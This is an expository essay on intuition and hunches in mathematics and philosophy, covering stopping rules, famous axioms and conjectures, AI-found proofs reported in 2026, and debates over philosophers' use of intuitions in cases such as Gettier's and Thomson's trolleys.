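One of his examples is benzene. After chemists accepted that it has a ring of six carbons, they could still ask whether the bonds in the ring alternated between two kinds or were all alike. If the bonds are all alike, the ring is symmetrical, so replacing two hydrogens gives the three compounds known from Kekulé's case. If they alternate in a fixed pattern, going left around the ring differs from going right, so replacing two hydrogens with two different substituents should give five. Chemists found three, so they could decide between the hypotheses by counting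 compounds, without precise measurements.

Platt believed that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing so quickly mainly because researchers there used this method systematically. He describes blackboards in Cambridge on which Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner wrote each new result, two or three possible explanations, and the experiments that could decide between them. But he supports the claim with successes from those fields and does not compare similar groups that did and didn't use the method. The problems in those fields may also have been unusually easy to divide into clear alternatives.

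The method has two further weaknesses. The true explanation may not be on the list, in which case the last one remaining is only the best of the wrong ones. An experiment may also rule out the true explanation. After the 1954 study, a doctor drawing up a tree of possible causes of ulcers would have crossed out bacteria. It would have been safer to give bacteria a low probability and list the study's assumptions, so that someone could reopen the question if one proved false.

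### Setting a stopping point

A hunch that fails one test may still be true. Fleisher warns against dropping a costly research programme at the first objection or piece of contrary evidence, because these are sometimes misleading. But someone following a hunch can always try again, so they also need a way to decide when to stop.

Suppose a chemist is 40 percent confident that a new catalyst can work under some conditions, and a working catalyst would be worth 50. Each round of trials costs 3 and has an even chance of finding the right conditions if they exist, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The table shows the position before each round if all earlier rounds have failed.

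| Round | Credence beforehand | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 10.0 | 3 |
| Second | 25% | 6.3 | 3 |
| Third | 14% | 3.6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 8% | 1.9 | 3 |

The chemist should stop after three failures, because a fourth round would cost more than it is likely to bring in. The 9 units already spent don't change this, but they will probably make it harder to stop, which is a good reason to choose the limit before starting.

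Peirce expected that in most research, each addition to knowledge would require more resources and be worth less as the subject developed. He also noticed exceptions. Lord Rayleigh's correction to the density of nitrogen looked like a minor refinement, but it led to the discovery of argon. Someone who follows a stopping rule will occasionally miss a discovery like that.

The chemist can stop working on the catalyst without ruling it out. She still gives it an 8 percent chance, which is enough to justify another round for anyone who can run the trials for less than 1.9 units. If she publishes her three failures, that person can start from 8 percent instead of 40.

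## Axioms and conjectures in the history of mathematics

Mathematicians have separate names for the two roles. An *axiom* is a claim they assume without proof and use to prove other things. A *conjecture* is a claim that someone thinks is probably true but has not proved. Many axioms began as intuitive starting points, and conjectures are hunches that somebody wrote down. Mathematics also has the advantage that people can sometimes settle a hunch completely, even if it takes centuries.

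### The parallel postulate

Euclid based the geometry of his *Elements*, written around 300 BC, on five postulates. Four are short, such as the postulate that all right angles are equal. The fifth, which is longer, is that if a line crosses two others and the interior angles on one side add up to less than two right angles, the two lines meet on that side when extended far enough. Given the other axioms, this is equivalent to saying that through any point outside a line there is exactly one parallel to it.

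Hardly anyone doubted that Euclid's fifth postulate was true, but many people thought it was too complicated to be an axiom, and for about two thousand years they tried to prove it from the others. In 1733 the Italian Jesuit Girolamo Saccheri assumed that it was false and looked for a contradiction. He derived a long series of strange theorems, then rejected the assumption on the basis of an intuition rather than a contradiction, saying it was "repugnant to the nature of the straight line". A century later János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently developed the same theorems into a new geometry.

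It is possible to see why nobody could find a proof by drawing a circle and counting only the points inside it as points. Call every chord of the circle a "line". Any two points still lie on exactly one line, and with suitable definitions of distance and angle, Euclid's other axioms hold as well. But if we pick a chord and a point that is not on it, many chords through that point never cross the first one inside the circle. The point therefore has many parallels. If the fifth postulate followed from the other axioms, it would be true wherever they are true, and here they are true and it is false. (This assumes that ordinary geometry, which we used to draw the circle, is itself free of contradictions.)

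Geometers took as a starting point that Euclid's parallel postulate is true, and they had a hunch that it followed from his other axioms. Two thousand years of failed proofs gave them little reason to doubt the postulate but good reason to doubt the hunch, which was false. The starting point turned out to combine two claims. One is about flat planes, and geometers still assume it when they study them. The other is about physical space and is for physicists to investigate.

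### Curves that fill squares

As Chudnoff explains in *In Search of Intuition*, a curve can pass through every point of a square. Giuseppe Peano described such a curve in 1890. Most people's first thought is that this is impossible, because a curve is the path of a moving point, and the point seems bound to leave gaps however tightly it zigzags.

The construction divides a minute into nine equal parts and a square into nine equal smaller squares. The moving point spends one part of the minute in each small square, going up the first column, down the second and up the third, so that it always moves into a neighbouring square. The construction then divides each part of the minute and each small square into nine in the same way, and continues without end. At any moment, the point is in one of the nine squares, in one of the nine squares inside that, and so on. These squares shrink to a single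 position, which is where the point is. Every position in the original square lies inside some such sequence of shrinking squares, so the point reaches it at some moment. The point never jumps, because at moments very close together it is in the same tiny square or in neighbouring ones.

The intuition that a curve cannot fill a square is correct about every stage of the construction that someone could draw. After a million rounds of division, a zigzag line through the tiny squares still leaves gaps, which vanish only in the limit. People are also right to sense some difference between a line and a square, since a curve that fills a square has to visit some points more than once.

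The mathematician Hans Hahn concluded from examples like this that "intuition is a wholly unreliable guide". Benoit Mandelbrot, who studied such curves in his work on fractals, replied that Hahn was "dead wrong" and that people could train their intuition to handle them. Chudnoff observes that training makes people comfortable with the facts, and that the dispute is about whether the facts come to seem true or people only get used to them. Chudnoff takes it at face value that intuitions can improve. If so, a false intuition about curves may be a reason to get more experience with curves rather than to stop using intuition.

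### Russell's paradox

Russell's case against the principle that every property defines a set takes only four steps:

1. Suppose that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it.
2. Then there is a set R of exactly those sets that are not members of themselves.
3. So any set x is a member of R if and only if x is not a member of x.
4. R is a set, so we can put R in place of x. Then R is a member of R if and only if R is not a member of R.

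The derivation uses only logic and the supposition in the first line, and it ends in a contradiction, so the supposition is false.

The German logician Gottlob Frege had made a version of this principle an axiom in a work meant to derive arithmetic from logic. Russell wrote to him about the problem in 1902, when the second volume was already in press. Frege added an appendix admitting that he had never found this axiom as evident as the others. He had correctly sensed which axiom was weakest but had used it anyway.

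In 1908 Ernst Zermelo proposed a weaker principle. For any set A and any property, there is a set of exactly those members of A that have the property. If we collect the members of A that are not members of themselves, the same reasoning shows only that this new set is not a member of A. So instead of a contradiction, we get the harmless theorem that no set contains everything.

Zermelo's principle is less natural than the one it replaced, and few people would have thought of it first. Mathematicians accepted it largely because it gave them the sets they needed without any known paradox.

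### How axioms earn acceptance

Kurt Gödel thought that people have something like a perception of sets. His evidence, in the 1964 version of *What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?*, was that "the axioms force themselves upon us as being true".

Russell thought the consequences of axioms usually support the axioms, rather than the reverse. In a 1907 paper, *The Regressive Method of Discovering the Premises of Mathematics*, he pointed out that people are surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than they are of any axiom from which a logician might derive it. Deriving it teaches us very little about 2 + 2, but it gives us a reason to accept the axioms. Physicists likewise accept a law because it implies what they observe. Russell called the method *regressive* because it goes back from consequences to premises. It works much like reflective equilibrium, with sums in place of judgements about cases.

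The two views are closer than they look. Gödel held that an axiom could deserve acceptance for its fruitful consequences even if it did not seem necessary, and Russell still needed people to find 2 + 2 = 4 obvious. He mainly disagreed with the first view about whether to apply intuition to the axioms or to their consequences.

Known cases raise problems for both views. Frege's principle seemed true to many logicians but was false. However, many different sets of axioms imply that 2 + 2 = 4, including some that contain a false axiom, so we cannot determine which set is right from the sums everyone already accepts. Russell accepted that his method makes axioms probable but not certain.

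### The axiom of choice

The *axiom of choice* is that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way of choosing one member from each. Russell used boots and socks to explain why this is not trivial. Someone with infinitely many pairs of boots can choose one from each pair by the rule "take the left boot". With infinitely many pairs of socks there is no such rule, because the socks in a pair are alike. According to the axiom, a selection exists anyway.

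In 1904 Zermelo used the axiom of choice to prove that every set has a *well-ordering*, an arrangement in which every non-empty part has a first member. The usual order of the whole numbers from 1 upwards is a well-ordering, but the usual order of the real numbers is not, since there is no smallest real number greater than zero. Émile Borel and other French mathematicians objected that Zermelo had proved that a well-ordering of the real numbers exists without giving a way to construct one.

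Zermelo replied in 1908 that the axiom was "intuitively evident and necessary for science" (quoted in D'Alessandro and Stevens, *Mature Intuition and Mathematical Understanding*). His reply combines Gödel's reason with Russell's. He pointed out that mathematicians had often used the axiom without noticing, to show that it was evident, and listed theorems that nobody knew how to prove without it, to show that it was necessary.

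The axiom also has a consequence that almost everyone finds absurd. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that a solid ball can be split into finitely many pieces that form two balls of the same size as the first after only sliding and turning. Five pieces are enough. This cannot be done to a physical object, because the pieces are infinitely intricate scatterings of points. They have no defined volume, so the obvious objection that moving pieces cannot change their total volume does not apply.

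The mathematician Jerry Bona joked that the axiom of choice is obviously true, the well-ordering principle is obviously false, and nobody can tell about Zorn's lemma. All three are equivalent given the other standard axioms, so anyone who shares the first two reactions has a false intuition and has to find another way to decide which one it is.

The axiom of choice is independent of the other axioms of set theory, as the parallel postulate is of Euclid's other axioms, so it can be neither proved nor disproved from them. Gödel showed in 1938 that if those other axioms are consistent, they remain consistent when the axiom of choice is added, and Paul Cohen showed the same for its denial in 1963.

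Nearly all mathematicians now use the axiom of choice. Its history fits Russell's account better than Gödel's, because critics who did not find the axiom evident in 1904 had little reason to find it more evident later, but plenty of reason to want the theorems that depend on it. Russell's method does not fully settle whether to accept it, though. Someone who is as sure that one ball cannot become two as that 2 + 2 = 4 can count Banach and Tarski's theorem as evidence against the axiom. Most mathematicians have instead treated the theorem, like Peano's curve, as a surprise about infinite objects that nobody had much experience with.

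### Pólya's conjecture

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for any n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors are counted each time, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Among the first ten numbers, exactly half (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) have an odd number of prime factors, and the rest (1, 4, 6, 9 and 10) have an even number, with 1 having none.

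The conjecture holds for every n below 906,150,257, where it first fails. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that the conjecture would require exact relations among certain numbers connected with the primes, and nobody knew a reason to expect such relations. In 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved that it must fail somewhere, without checking each n in turn or finding a particular counterexample. Minoru Tanaka found the smallest counterexample in 1980.

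Hundreds of millions of successes should not have made Pólya's conjecture almost certain, because a false conjecture might easily pass the same test. Suppose someone is 50 percent confident in a conjecture of this kind and thinks that, if it were false, it would still have an 80 percent chance of holding for the first million numbers. A true conjecture would certainly hold for them, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and a million successes should raise their confidence only to about 56 percent. Ingham's argument was more useful than another million cases because it dealt with all numbers at once.

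### Multiplication and pretty bounds

At school, children multiply two n-digit numbers by multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps. Until 1960 leading mathematicians thought that no method could do much better. Then Anatoly Karatsuba, a student in Moscow, found one. Scientific American illustrates it with 12 × 34. The school method uses four small multiplications: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's method uses three:

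- 1 × 3 = 3, which gives the hundreds.
- 2 × 4 = 8, which gives the units.
- (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting the 3 and the 8 leaves 10, which gives the tens.

The answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. Saving one multiplication in four hardly matters here, but with long numbers a computer can split each half again and again, and the number of steps falls to about n^1.58.

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two n-digit numbers to about n × log n × log log n. The logarithm grows very slowly, so this is not far above n. Even so, computer scientists found the formula "disturbingly inelegant", according to Communications of the ACM. Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that n log n steps would be enough, and Harvey and van der Hoeven proved it in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, first released in 2019.

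Experts widely believed that no algorithm could multiply two n-bit integers in fewer than about n log n steps, but in October 2026 OpenAI published one, found by its AI, that needs only about n × (log n)^(1 − κ), where κ is a tiny positive number. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called the new bound "utterly ridiculous" and remarked that most of the other results OpenAI had released at the time were at least supposed to be true. He still found the argument plausible. Others have since checked an improved version by computer, with κ equal to 2^−14.38, or about 0.00005. The belief was therefore false, although for numbers a trillion bits long the new formula is less than 0.02% smaller than n log n, too small a difference to notice in practice.

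Many people expected n log n because of a common hunch that the true answer to a question like this will be "pretty". The computer scientist Bill Gasarch discusses this hunch in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). It led people to think, rightly, that Schönhage and Strassen's original formula could be improved, but also that n log n could not be.

It has a mixed record on other problems. In 1976 two mathematicians independently found a fast method for planning a round trip through many cities that is never more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. Some people suspected that 1.5 was the best possible, but in 2020 a team lowered it by about one part in 10^36. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square grids of numbers, takes about n^ω steps. Many experts expected ω to be 2, which would mean that multiplying the grids takes hardly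 longer than writing them down. OpenAI's October release lowered the known exponent from about 2.371 to 2.25. Gasarch wrote on October 25 that 2.25 was pretty enough to be the true answer, and that he would believe it was if nobody improved it within 23 days. On November 24 OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4.

Both 2 and 9/4 are pretty values for the exponent, so nobody could have used prettiness to tell which was right. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who had "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2. He had no strong argument that it was higher, but he was sceptical of them because he saw no strong argument that it was 2 either. Failing to find a faster method is weak evidence that there isn't one, as Karatsuba's teachers discovered.

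### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. The *Riemann hypothesis*, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if the hypothesis is true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the expected number.

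Riemann treated his hypothesis as a hunch. He wrote that it was very likely true, but that he had set aside the search for a proof after a few brief, unsuccessful attempts because he did not need the result for his immediate purpose. Computers have since checked more than ten trillion zeros and found all of them on the line. This is not very reassuring, because Pólya's conjecture also held in many checked cases before it was disproved. André Weil's proof of a similar statement for a different family of functions in the 1940s was probably better evidence. But the number theorist J. E. Littlewood wrote in 1962 that he believed the hypothesis was false.

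On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. He wrote it in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent programs confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the steps.

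Even this proof has starting points. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice. A sceptic about choice need not worry much here, because the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers, and Gödel's 1938 work implies that any such statement provable with the axiom of choice is also provable without it.

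The proof shows that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians are still working out why. A computer check can make someone certain of a theorem without giving them any sense of why it had to be true. Rubinstein's human-readable guide to the proof reached 265 pages in two days and still relied on thirteen claims it did not prove. Chudnoff quotes Felix Klein's demand that mathematicians not consider a subject exhausted until it has become "intuitively evident", and by that standard a great deal of work remains.

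### Conditional theorems

Mathematicians have used the Riemann hypothesis without a proof of it, by writing conditional theorems. A *conditional theorem* has the form "if this conjecture is true, then so is that claim". Its author uses the conjecture as a premise, as people do with starting points, but openly states that it is an assumption and still needs to be proved.

A good example is the test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. To test an odd number n, choose a smaller number a, called the base, and then:

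1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd, and call that d.
2. Find the remainder when a^d is divided by n. Then do the same for a^(2d), a^(4d) and so on, doubling the exponent each time and stopping at (n − 1)/2.
3. If the first remainder is 1, or any of the remainders is n − 1, then n passes. Otherwise n is not prime.

A prime passes the test with every base. If n is prime and a is the base, a^(n − 1) always leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Also, if the square of a number leaves remainder 1, the number itself leaves either 1 or n − 1. So if someone starts with a^(n − 1) and keeps halving the exponent, the remainder stays at 1 until it becomes n − 1 or the exponent is odd and can't be halved again.

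Some numbers that are not prime also pass, such as 2047, which is 23 × 89. Halving 2046 once gives 1023, so the test in base 2 uses the remainder of 2^1023 when divided by 2047. Since 2^11 is 2048, it leaves remainder 1, and 1023 is a multiple of 11, so 2^1023 also leaves remainder 1 and 2047 passes. With base 3 the remainder is neither 1 nor 2046, which shows that 2047 is not prime without requiring its factors.

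To be sure that a number is prime, one must know how many bases to try. The *generalised Riemann hypothesis* extends Riemann's claim to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. If it is true, every odd number that is not prime fails the test for at least one base no greater than 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. Miller's original result was less exact, and Eric Bach later worked out the constant 2. For 2047, this means trying bases up to 116. For a hundred-digit number, it means trying at most about 106,000 bases, while looking for factors one by one could take up to 10^50 divisions.

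A number that fails the test is certainly not prime. Until November 2026, passing with every base up to the limit proved a number prime only on the assumption that the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. A proof of the ordinary Riemann hypothesis alone would not have removed this condition, but Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. So mathematicians can now drop the condition from Miller's theorem, and from many others, without changing anything else in them.

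The practical effect is small. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena had already found a reasonably fast test that needs no unproved hypothesis, though it is slower than Miller's. Most software chooses the bases at random. A composite number passes with at most a quarter of the bases, so the chance that it passes with 40 random bases is less than one in 10^24.

A mathematician can even use a conjecture without having any opinion about whether it is true. In 1918 Erich Hecke showed that a claim by Carl Friedrich Gauss about quantities called class numbers is true if a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn showed that the claim is also true if the hypothesis is false, which completed the proof.

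Sometimes the conjecture turns out to be false. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which concerns puzzles about switches. Each rule in a puzzle names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The problem is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. With n switches there are 2^n settings, and the hypothesis is that the time needed in the worst case is exponential (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Computer scientists proved many theorems that assume the hypothesis and conclude that no method can solve some other problem faster than a given bound.

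In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with a faster method that the company's AI had found, and OpenAI refuted it independently. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's method is no better than trying every setting unless a puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches or rules, which no computer could store. Even so, the theorems that assumed the hypothesis now have a false premise. They are still true as conditionals, but they no longer give anyone a reason to believe their conclusions. Those conclusions may still be true, so computer scientists will have to look for new arguments. Because the theorems stated their assumption explicitly, computer scientists know which conclusions need them.

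### What selected cases can show

A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that some kind of intuition is never wrong. Frege's axiom refuted the idea that whatever seems obvious to expert logicians must be true. People can also learn from such cases where to be careful. The intuition about curves went wrong in moving from finite stages to a limit, and Pólya made a mistake in generalizing from small numbers to all numbers.

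Famous cases can't show how often intuition is right. Suppose mathematicians had 1,000 hunches and 900 were true. If historians wrote about 30 of the true ones and 30 of the 100 false ones, because mistakes make better stories, a reader would think hunches were right half the time. Hahn's verdict on intuition has this problem, since he picked examples that were famous for being surprising.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Mathematicians test most of their hunches privately and soon drop the ones that fail. Only a hunch that survives is likely to become a named conjecture, so a list of named conjectures leaves out many failures. Successful hunches also make good stories. D'Alessandro and Stevens describe how William Thurston spent years getting to know a class of three-dimensional spaces and came to suspect that all three-dimensional spaces could be described geometrically in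 a certain way. He proved a large part of this, and Grigori Perelman proved the rest in 2003. As with Marshall and Warren's work on ulcers, people seldom hear about similar hunches that led nowhere.

OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) comments on several of them. One confirmed a conjecture about computing with very little memory that nobody had seriously doubted. Another proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems and which many experts had doubted. A third, about building quantum operations, was the opposite of what most experts expected. Harvey's remark that most of the results were supposed to be true suggests that experts' expectations were fairly accurate overall.

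Even this batch is not a fair sample, because it contains only problems that the AI solved and that OpenAI decided to publish. People may also misremember what they expected. To measure how reliable mathematicians' hunches are, someone would have to choose a list of open problems, record experts' predictions and their confidence in them, and wait for the answers. Mathematicians can often find out whether they were right by looking for a proof or a counterexample, so the result might not apply to people who rarely find out.

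## What philosophers and scientists do and say with intuitions

Few fields keep a record of their members' intuitions, so researchers studying how experts use intuitions have mostly had to read what the experts publish or survey them.

The usual view in philosophy is that intuitions serve as evidence. Ichikawa quotes Alvin Goldman, who wrote in 2007 that an extensive and open reliance on intuition is one thing that sets philosophy's methods apart from those of the sciences. Several philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, Herman Cappelen, Max Deutsch and Ichikawa himself, now deny that philosophers use intuitions as evidence, which is different from claiming that intuitions are bad evidence.

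Nevin Climenhaga, who holds the usual view, describes the dispute in a post for Oxford University Press (2019). Suppose Smith brings about the best outcome but seems to have acted wrongly in doing so. A philosopher might argue in either of two ways:

- Smith acted wrongly. So morality doesn't always require people to bring about the best outcome.
- It seems to me that Smith acted wrongly, which is evidence that he did. So morality doesn't always require people to bring about the best outcome.

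Both sides agree that philosophers use the first argument, but they disagree about whether philosophers also rely on the second, which begins with a fact about the philosopher's own mind. The answer affects how much other people's intuitions matter. If most people think Smith did nothing wrong, a philosopher who relies on the second argument has to explain why their own impression should count for more, while one who relies on the first can ask what reason those people have for their view.

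### Counting the word

*How Distinctive Is Philosophers' Intuition Talk?* (Andow 2015) ranks academic disciplines by the share of their journal articles from 2000 to 2009 that contain "intuition" or a related word such as "counter-intuitive". Philosophy ranks first, finance second, linguistics fifth, law twelfth and psychology twenty-seventh. An earlier study by Andow, covering 1900 to 2009, confirmed that philosophers use these words much more than they once did. The same growth occurred across academia, in English fiction and in *Time* magazine, so the increase among philosophers is weak evidence that they had adopted a new method.

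Andow also searched transcripts of 160 lectures at British universities, forty from each of four broad areas. The words turned up in fifteen lectures: five in the social sciences, five in the physical sciences, three in the arts and humanities and two in the life sciences. Leaving out philosophy lectures and two uses by a speaker with limited English, he had only twenty-five uses to examine. He then read thirty-nine articles from finance, linguistics, law and psychology. He chose articles that contained the words, so they can show how people in those fields talk about intuition but not how often. He suggests that intuitions may do more to help explain ideas than to justify them.

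Zoe Ashton and Moti Mizrahi, who also searched large digital archives, argue that philosophers appealed to intuition long before the 1960s, when the practice is commonly thought to have begun. They argue that talk of intuition reflects a real method rather than just a manner of speaking.

It is hard to tell from searches like these what a writer means by the word. Jonathan Tallant found physicists who recommend observing something repeatedly to "get some intuition" about it, which is advice about training. Cappelen found that philosophers often use "intuitively" as a hedge, or to mark what people would say before they had a theory. Cian Dorr thinks writers often use it just to be polite, because baldly asserting one premise after another can seem like bullying the reader. On that reading, "intuitively, the man is free" means little more than "the man is free, and I'm not going to argue for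 it here".

### Cappelen's three marks

To find out whether philosophers rely on intuitions, someone has to look at their arguments. Cappelen, in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, complains that nobody had done this properly. He says that if someone claimed that philosophers tend to eat carrots while writing about thought experiments, we would ask for evidence about their eating habits.

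In *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), Cappelen went through well-known papers looking for any of three marks of an intuitive judgement, which Tobia (2015), in *Philosophical Method and Intuitions as Assumptions*, lists as follows:

1. *Phenomenology*: the judgement has a distinctive feel.
2. *Rock*: the judgement justifies other claims but needs no justification itself.
3. *Conceptual*: the judgement is justified only by the person's grasp of the concepts involved.

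One mark would have been enough, but Cappelen found none of them in the cases he studied.

Most of the argument has been about Rock, which is close to being a starting point. Philosophers treat a verdict as Rock if they state it, build on it and would think it out of place to be asked for reasons. Cappelen and Deutsch point out that philosophers who present famous thought experiments tend to give reasons for their verdicts.

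Edmund Gettier's three-page paper of 1963 is a good example of how philosophers use intuitions. A man has strong evidence that his rival will get a job, and he has counted ten coins in the rival's pocket. He infers that the person who will get the job has ten coins in their pocket. But the man himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but he doesn't seem to know it, so knowledge must be more than justified true belief. Gettier writes that it is "equally clear" that the man doesn't know, and then gives a reason. The belief is true because of the coins in the man's own pocket, and he doesn't know how many there are.

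Ethan Landes thinks that Gettier's word "clear" appeals to intuition and that Gettier therefore offers two kinds of support. Herok replies by imagining someone who says it is clear that a man has no doctorate in philosophy, because the man doesn't know who Kant and Hegel were. Here "clear" only means that the reason is strong.

An author who gives a reason for a claim may still think the claim didn't need one. A logician can derive 2 + 2 = 4 from axioms but would be just as sure of it without the derivation. Tobia therefore thinks Cappelen made Rock too demanding, and that an intuition can help support an argument even if further reasons might strengthen or overturn it. Cappelen expected this response, and complains that people who defend intuitions first describe them so vaguely that nobody could detect one in a text, then point out that he hasn't proved there are none.

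Cappelen is right that people who make a claim about what philosophers do should be able to say how they found out. But his own reading doesn't settle what philosophers do either. He says he had no simple method for applying the marks and "just read carefully and then improvised". David Chalmers adds that a lack of textual evidence for a practice is not textual evidence against it.

### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

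Readers often accept a verdict about a case without being able to say why. Cappelen attributes this to the great deal that people know but can't easily bring to mind. Most people have never considered whether more than 32,184 people live in Belgium, but they know that more do.

Cappelen applies this to an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. A man has heard of Richard Feynman but can say only that he is "a physicist or something", which is also true of thousands of other people. When the man uses the name, he still seems to be talking about Feynman. According to Cappelen, readers can know this because they have spent their lives using names and hearing others use them. If pressed, they can usually give some reasons. For example, people would blame the man for saying false things about Feynman, which suggests that he is talking about Feynman.

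Cappelen denies that this has anything to do with intuition, partly because it can take slow, careful thought. This part of the dispute is mostly about the word "intuition". A reader who finds the verdict obvious before working out any reasons has an intuition in the wide sense, as does a nurse whose feeling about a baby comes from years on the ward. If Cappelen is right about where such verdicts come from, we can ask the same questions about them as about the nurse's hunch. These include whether the case is like the ones the person learned from and how much relevant experience they have, which for most people is plenty with names but very little with brain transplants.

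### Plato's borrowed weapons

Herok's thesis is narrower than Cappelen's. He argues that nobody in ethics publicly offers the fact that a claim is intuitive as evidence for that claim. He accepts that philosophers use many premises that happen to be intuitive, and that intuitions help them decide what to investigate.

Herok also accepts that an intuition can be evidence for something other than its own content. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and many people's first impulse is to refuse to plug in. That impulse is evidence against the psychological theory that people are motivated only by pleasure. Herok denies that Nozick also offers it as evidence that people *should* refuse.

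Herok's oldest example comes from the first book of Plato's *Republic*, where the speakers credit the poet Simonides with defining justice as telling the truth and paying back what one has received. Socrates objects that it would not be just to return borrowed weapons to a friend who has since gone mad. A little later, another speaker explains that friends owe each other good and not harm.

Supporters of the usual view say that Plato relies on the verdict because it is intuitive. Herok thinks Plato uses the principle about friends to justify the verdict. Someone could reply that Plato instead infers the principle from the verdict, because the principle best explains why returning the weapons would be wrong. Herok doubts this for two reasons. People who argue that an explanation is the best normally compare it with others, and Plato mentions no others. Plato also introduces the principle with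 the Greek word for "for", which is an odd way to introduce an explanation that still needs defending, just as it would be odd to begin an argument about who made crop circles with "Crop circles exist because humans made them".

Elijah Chudnoff suggests that the principle may simply help readers see that the verdict is true. A well-known drawing can be seen as either an old woman or a young one. Someone who sees only the old woman may see the young one after being told that the old woman's nose is the young woman's jaw. The hint isn't evidence that the drawing shows a young woman. But Herok points out that people find the verdict about the weapons obvious without hearing the principle, so they don't seem to need a hint.

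Herok's reading of the passage is reasonable, but the passage is weak evidence for a general thesis. Socrates states the verdict first and says he presumes everyone would agree. The principle comes afterwards, from someone interpreting Simonides, and Plato gives no argument for it. If the principle supports the verdict, the starting point is a claim about friends rather than a claim about weapons.

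### Thomson's trolleys

Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1985 paper on the trolley problem gives Herok more material, because Thomson describes what she did when other people's verdicts differed from her own.

Thomson begins by comparing a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy one with the driver of a runaway trolley, who can steer it away from five people onto a side track where it will kill one. Everyone Thomson asked said that the driver may turn the trolley and that the surgeon may not operate. Philippa Foot, who had introduced the trolley problem, argued that the surgeon must choose between killing one and letting five die, and that killing one is worse. The driver, on her account, will kill people either way, and killing five is worse than killing one.

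Thomson then replaces the driver with a bystander standing next to a switch. If the bystander does nothing, five people die, but the bystander hasn't killed them. Foot's principle implies that the bystander must not throw the switch. But throwing it seems permissible, so Thomson rejects the principle. She proposes instead that someone may redirect a threat from five people to one as long as the means they use don't themselves violate an important right of that person. This principle allows the bystander to throw the switch, but doesn't allow anyone to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

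In one variation, the bystander can reach the switch only by crossing land that belongs to the person on the side track, or by using that person's nail file, without permission. Thomson's friends thought this was permissible, but it wasn't obvious to her. She decided they must be right because the property rights were trivial. In another variation, a mayor has invited a hospital patient to picnic on a disused side track and promised that no trolley will ever come that way. Now only the mayor can turn a trolley onto that track and save five others. To Thomson's "great surprise", her friends thought the mayor could do this too. She wasn't convinced, because the promise might have given the patient an important right.

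Herok argues that if Thomson had been treating intuitions as data, she might have counted how many people shared each verdict, compared how strongly they felt, or suspected that someone's judgement was faulty. Instead, she looked for reasons. This is good evidence about how she handled disagreement, but it is less clear that she treated the original verdicts in the same way, since the bystander case led her to reject Foot's principle before she had anything to replace it.

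In 1985 Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why redirecting threats should be an exception, but she still thought it permissible for the bystander to throw the switch. By 2008 she had decided that it was not. Alexander Friedman had persuaded her that nobody had ever given a satisfactory account of why it would be permissible, and that this was because there was no such account. Thomson gave up her verdict after the search for support failed, as people do with a hunch. If the verdict had been a starting point for her, she could have replied that it didn't need an account.

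Some of Thomson's other claims do look like starting points. In her 1985 paper, she takes for granted that people have rights that can outweigh the total good. In her 2008 paper, she says it is "intuitively plausible" that duties not to harm people are weightier than duties to help them. Herok doubts that she is weighing one intuition against another here, because she gives no reason for counting one more than the other. But people often weigh considerations without saying how, so her sentence fits either interpretation.

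### Claims that nobody argues for

Every argument has some premises that its author doesn't argue for, because arguments have to end somewhere. Herok says this doesn't make those premises intuitions. An author can mention that Tehran is closer to Isfahan than to Shiraz without giving a source, because readers either know it or can look it up. The claim is part of the *common ground*, which is what the author assumes readers already accept, for whatever reason. An author can even argue from a claim without believing it, granting it only for the sake of argument.

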